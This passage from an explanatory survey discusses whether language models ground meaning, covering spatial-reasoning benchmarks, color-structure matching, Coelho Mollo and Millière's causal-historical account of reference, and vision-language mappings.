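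A model that has been shown north and east can name south and west using only two pairs of opposites, north/south and east/west. GPT-3's success in 2022 with directions it had not been shown is therefore evidence that it used relations between words, but not necessarily that it had anything like a map.

### Routes and viewpoints

Yamada, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models*, looked for something closer to a map. Their questions describe a walk in which the traveler finds an object at each stop. For example, the traveler might go up to a banana, right to an orange, down to a grape and then left, and the model is asked what is there. The last step returns to the start, so the answer is the object found there, but the model can work that out only by tracking where each step leads.

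On walks of eight steps, GPT-4 got 69 percent right on a square grid, 22 percent on a ring, 20 percent on a triangular grid and 5 percent on a hexagonal one. Eighteen people who answered samples of the same questions got 90, 78, 58 and 41 percent right, in the same order. Both did best on square grids, perhaps because these are the most familiar. The comparison somewhat favors the people, who could take time to work out their answers, while GPT-4 had to answer without any explanation.

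GPT-4's mistakes are more informative than its scores. In another version, the prompt listed all the objects on a three-by-three grid, row by row. When GPT-4 gave the wrong object, it was often three or six places away in the list, which is one or two rows directly above or below. If GPT-4 had treated the objects as a simple list, errors should have become steadily less common with distance, so it seems to have kept track of at least some of the two-dimensional layout. Models' internal representations also contain spatial information. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) could use them to predict where stars and constellations are in the sky for most of the seven models they studied.

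Tracking directions is harder when they depend on which way the traveler is facing. Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, gave models a path as a list of coordinates and asked for instructions for following it. In one version, the directions were fixed, like those of a compass, so "right" always meant the same side of the grid. In the other, they changed as the traveler turned. Qwen-72b, a text-only model, wrote correct instructions for every path with fixed directions but for only 47 percent with changing ones. GPT-4o fell from 89 to 67 percent, often because it reverted to the fixed directions partway through a path.

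Gemini 3 Pro got everything right in both versions. On a harder task that combined following a route with recognizing shapes made of blocks, it scored 0.62 on a measure that gives partial credit. Gemini also learned from images, so its success doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone. But images may not be the reason it succeeded. Sidhu and Hockenmaier compared four smaller text-only models with similar models that had also learned from images, and the models that had seen images were not consistently better.

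Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, which used descriptions of household scenes in eight languages. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89 percent of questions about basic facts but only about 23 percent of those that required taking a different viewpoint or working out a direction. All 12 models that could handle the basic questions did much worse on these. But in a small pilot study, people who read the same kind of descriptions got none of the hard viewpoint questions right in any of the eight languages. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the limits of working memory when a scene comes only as text. These people failed despite a lifetime of seeing and moving around, so a model's failure on the same questions is weak evidence that it lacks something only such experience could provide.

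## Whether a matching structure amounts to grounding, 2022 to 2026

Neither study claimed to have found a grounded model. Abdou and colleagues presented their color results as a modest step. Patel and Pavlick suggested that large text-only models might learn a conceptual structure rich enough that people could later ground the models in the world with very little data, instead of building grounded representations from scratch.

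In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), Pavlick argued more broadly that a lack of direct grounding doesn't prevent a model from representing meaning, and that it was too early to rule out large language models as models of human language. Whether she is right depends partly on how much a matching structure can achieve without any link to the world, and on what kind of link would be enough.

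### Why a match leaves reference open

The main objection dates from 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman criticized Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts relate to one another. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing except how many parts there are, because one can always find relations with that structure among that many things. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière raised the same objection to grounding language models through structure alone.

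Suppose a model arranges six color words in a circle, and there are six coins in a drawer. Someone numbers the coins 1 to 6 and calls two coins neighbors if their numbers are consecutive or are 1 and 6. The coins now have the same structure as the words, but "red" still isn't about a coin.

This example is unfair to the two studies, because someone invented the neighbor relation just to get a match. CIELAB describes human perception and was in use long before anyone compared it with embeddings. A match with CIELAB is therefore much more informative than a match with the coins, but it can still leave open which word goes with which color.

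If red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta lie at equal steps around a circle, and a model arranges the six words in the same way, then pairing each word with its own color preserves every distance. Moving every word one step, so that "red" goes with yellow and "yellow" with green, also preserves them. The six rotations, counting the one that moves nothing, and their six mirror images give 12 perfect matches, and only one of them pairs every word with its own color.

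Real colors are less regular. For example, the brightest yellow looks much lighter than the brightest blue. Irregularities like this would rule out most wrong pairings if embeddings reproduced them accurately, but the measured fit between embeddings and CIELAB has been weak so far. The shuffled controls in the 2021 study suggest that most wrong pairings fit badly, but some could still fit as well as the right one.

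Even if there were only one best way to pair the words with colors, that wouldn't show that the words refer to colors. Twelve hues spaced evenly around a circle have the same arrangement as the twelve months, with January next to December. Something other than the arrangement has to determine whether a set of words refers to hues or to months.

In Patel and Pavlick's experiment, the solved examples helped identify the correct match. On the color circle, one correct example would reduce the 12 possible matches to two, and a second would leave only one, unless the two colors were opposite each other. So a matching structure could greatly reduce the number of examples needed for grounding, without providing grounding itself.

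### Causal links and a history of selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that text-only models can be grounded, but that a matching structure alone isn't enough. They distinguish five things researchers call grounding. A word's representation may be linked to sights and movements, to other words, or to facts in a database. Two speakers may also ground a conversation by making sure they understand each other. None of these four explains how the representations involved came to be about the world. The fifth, referential grounding, is whatever makes a representation about a particular thing.

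They make one exception, for the word "and". Its meaning may be only the role it plays in reasoning, so a model could learn it from relations among words. Color words are different because they are supposed to refer to something in the world.

In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière discussed the color study and the grid-world study as evidence that models learn some of the world's structure. They argued that such structure could contribute to grounding when causal and historical links also connect the model to the world. They mistakenly wrote that GPT-3 received color names and produced RGB codes, when it received the codes and produced the names.

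Coelho Mollo and Millière's later argument depends much less on structure. Their June 2025 revision no longer cites the color study or Newman, and it mentions the grid-world study only in a footnote. The final version, published in February 2026, gives two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world through a causal chain, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

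Their standard example is a group of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Edges in front of an animal cause these neurons to fire, which meets the first condition. Evolution preserved the neurons because detecting edges helped animals survive, which meets the second. The first condition alone would be too weak, since smoke carries information about fire without representing it. Having a function also makes error possible, because neurons that fire when no edge is there, as in some visual illusions, are failing to perform theirs.

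A language model can meet the first condition fairly easily. People see red things and write about them, and the model is trained on their text. This connection to red things is indirect, but people also rely on many indirect connections. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because they learned about it from others.

The comparison with uranium is weak in one respect, because someone who learns about uranium from a book already connects words such as "metal" and "heavy" with things they have seen or lifted, while a text-only model has no such words to start from. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this complete dependence on other people's experience is a substantial difference, but they don't think it prevents reference.

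### What training selects for

The second condition is harder to meet, because next-word training rewards a model for predicting the right word, whatever the world is like. Coelho Mollo and Millière's most straightforward answer is that companies train modern chatbots further, using people's judgments of which answers are better. If the judges prefer true answers, this training favors internal states that help the model give them. Success then depends on what the world is like, at least as far as the judges know.

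This answer doesn't apply to the models in the two studies. BERT, GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 learned to predict text and had no such further training. If their color and direction words referred to anything, it must have been because of learning to predict text alone.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction may sometimes be enough for grounding. Because the same situation can be described in many ways, a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing descriptions. They cite Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that its internal states recorded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece, or held the opponent's. When they changed a piece in this record, the model predicted moves that fitted the altered board.

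Color is a much less favorable case than Othello. In Othello, the rules and the position on the board determine which moves are legal, so tracking the board is the best way to predict them. Nothing about color determines that people write "Red Army", or that they write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana". To predict such phrases well, a model needs to track how people talk about color, which only partly depends on how things look. Compass directions are closer to Othello because a few strict rules relate them, but people also use "north" and "west" for regions and political groups.

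Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model's internal states might represent things that don't line up with human concepts, because models learn under very different pressures from people. The state for "red" might then represent a pattern in how people talk about red things rather than the color itself. In the October 2026 tests by Loyola and colleagues, models matched each other across languages more closely than they matched CIELAB. This result is compatible with that possibility, but it doesn't show what the states represent.

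Solved examples in a prompt may provide another history of selection, though a very short one. Some research suggests that a model can do something like learning while it processes them. Coelho Mollo and Millière use Patel and Pavlick's color task to illustrate this, because whether an answer is correct depends on the world.

The examples in the prompt narrowed down which match GPT-3 should use, but it is doubtful that they also connected it to colors in this task. In the rotated world, an answer was correct if it fitted the researchers' labels, even though those labels did not match the real world. RGB codes are also text. The code (255, 0, 0) goes with red only because people built screens that use it that way, so an example linking the code to "red" connects the model to the color through another human convention.

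### What a history requirement implies

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model that, by an extraordinary coincidence, has exactly the same internal numbers as a trained one. The two models would give the same answers to every question. Because Coelho Mollo and Millière's account requires a history, it has the strange consequence that only the trained model's states would refer to anything, because nothing selected the other's states to do a job.

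If they are right, no comparison of embeddings with colors could settle whether a model is grounded, because the two models would get the same scores on RSA and on Patel and Pavlick's task. This follows from a widely held view about biological functions, on which a heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive. Anyone who thinks that meaning depends on what a system can do now will probably still see the consequence as a reason to reject the account.

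Another objection, raised by the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod in 2024, is that further training with human judgments is a fairly small addition to an already impressive model, so it would be odd if it made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaning are separate matters, since some simple animals have internal states that represent things, while a complex system could produce impressive output without representing anything.

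Coelho Mollo and Millière also limit their claim in their reply. They say that a model could represent things without understanding language or having a mind, just as edge-detecting neurons represent edges without understanding them. One reader of their 2026 summary asked how such a model differs from a simple automatic controller, whose settings engineers also adjust until it works. On their account, the two may differ less than the word "meaning" suggests.

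Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

### Connecting words to images

Anders Søgaard, last author on the color study, gives structure a larger role in grounding. According to Eichholtz's *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023), he proposes connecting a language model's word vectors to the vectors that a computer vision model produces for images of objects. If the two sets are arranged similarly, a linear mapping can take each word to the region for the right kind of object. A system that learned this mapping would connect "apple" with a representation of apples that didn't come from language.

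Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compared 12 text-only language models with 14 vision models and, as Coelho Mollo and Millière report, found that the two kinds of model arrange concepts in broadly similar ways. Within each family of language models, the larger ones matched the vision models more closely. The comparison covered many more concepts than colors and directions, and neither kind of model needs to be trained on the other's data for the arrangements to become similar.

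If researchers fit the mapping using known pairs, such as the word "apple" and pictures of apples, they have already supplied the matches for those words. The shared structure helps extend the mapping to words that weren't among the pairs, as it did in Patel and Pavlick's experiment. A mapping found without any pairs would be stronger evidence for Søgaard's view, but it would have to avoid the wrong matches that a regular structure allows.

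Coelho Mollo and Millière's more basic objection is that image vectors are representations too. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict these recordings. The model would have rich links between the word "red" and recorded sights, but it would still only be predicting data that other beings had collected. A link between words and images therefore can't explain reference unless something else explains how the images came to represent the world.

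Pavlick's group tested a link of this kind. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, found a way around the text-only input that had limited Patel and Pavlick. They took a vision model and a language model, left both unchanged, and trained only a linear layer between them. For an image vector h, the layer computes

e = Wh + b

where training on captioned images sets the numbers in W and b. The result, e, has the same length as a word embedding, so the language model can process it as if it were part of a sentence.

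With only this layer trained, the language model could describe pictures and answer questions about them, with results competitive with those of MAGMA, a system whose developers had also adjusted the vision model. A linear layer can stretch, rotate and combine the dimensions of the image vectors, but it can't do the more complicated processing of a deep network. Much of the information about the images must therefore already have been in a form the language model could use.

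The researchers compared three vision models to test whether this depended on earlier training with language. CLIP was trained on images with captions, a second model on images with category labels, and BEIT on images alone. All three conveyed visual properties, such as whether an animal was large or small, about equally well. CLIP and the model trained on labels conveyed the exact category, such as hippo or elephant, better than BEIT did, and so scored higher on the captioning and question-answering tests.

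BEIT's success with visual properties is the most relevant result, because that model was trained without text. It suggests that vision and language models independently arrange some properties in similar ways. The result gives less support to Patel and Pavlick's suggestion that grounding might need very little data, because the linear layer was trained on a large collection of captioned images, while Patel and Pavlick's prompts contained a few dozen examples.

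Coelho Mollo and Millière would not count this layer as a new source of reference. They discuss similar systems, in which a mapping connects a vision model to an unchanged language model, and conclude that the language model keeps whatever reference it already had. The same goes for an unchanged language model that plans a robot's actions. Training a model on whether the robot's actions succeed is different, because this selects internal states that help the robot act in the world. In 2026, they named Google's Gemini Robotics among recent systems trained on images, language and actions together.

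### Sensory and motor experience

The arguments about reference leave open how much of the world's structure text contains. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing models' ratings of about 4,400 words with two existing sets of human ratings, one from 829 people and the other from about 3,500. Some scales had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word is. Others measured how strongly people experience a thing through a particular sense, or through actions with a particular body part.

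The models agreed with people most on the non-sensory scales, less on the sensory ones, and least on those about movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on scales related to vision. This suggests that the text-only models agreed less with people partly because they lacked sensory experience, although the two kinds of model also differed in other ways.

These ratings measure something different from the arrangement of colors. A model might place orange between red and yellow and still give an inaccurate rating of how much people rely on sight when they think of a sunset. An inaccurate rating also would not show that a word fails to refer. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a model can be wrong about something and still represent it, just as a person can have false beliefs about uranium.

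Part of the gap may also come from how researchers prompt the models. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (October 2025), Wang, Isola and Cheung gave text-only models written descriptions and told them to imagine seeing or hearing what was described. They then compared the models' internal representations with those of vision and audio models that had processed the matching images or sounds, checking whether each text-only model and its vision or audio counterpart placed the same items close together.

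Instructing the language model to see moved its representations closer to those of the vision model, and instructing it to hear moved them closer to those of the audio model. The instructions added no image or sound, so the model must have drawn on something it had learned from text. A test without such an instruction could therefore underestimate how much perceptual structure a model has. But the study compared the language model with other models rather than with people, and it didn't cover movement, where Xu and colleagues had found the weakest agreement.
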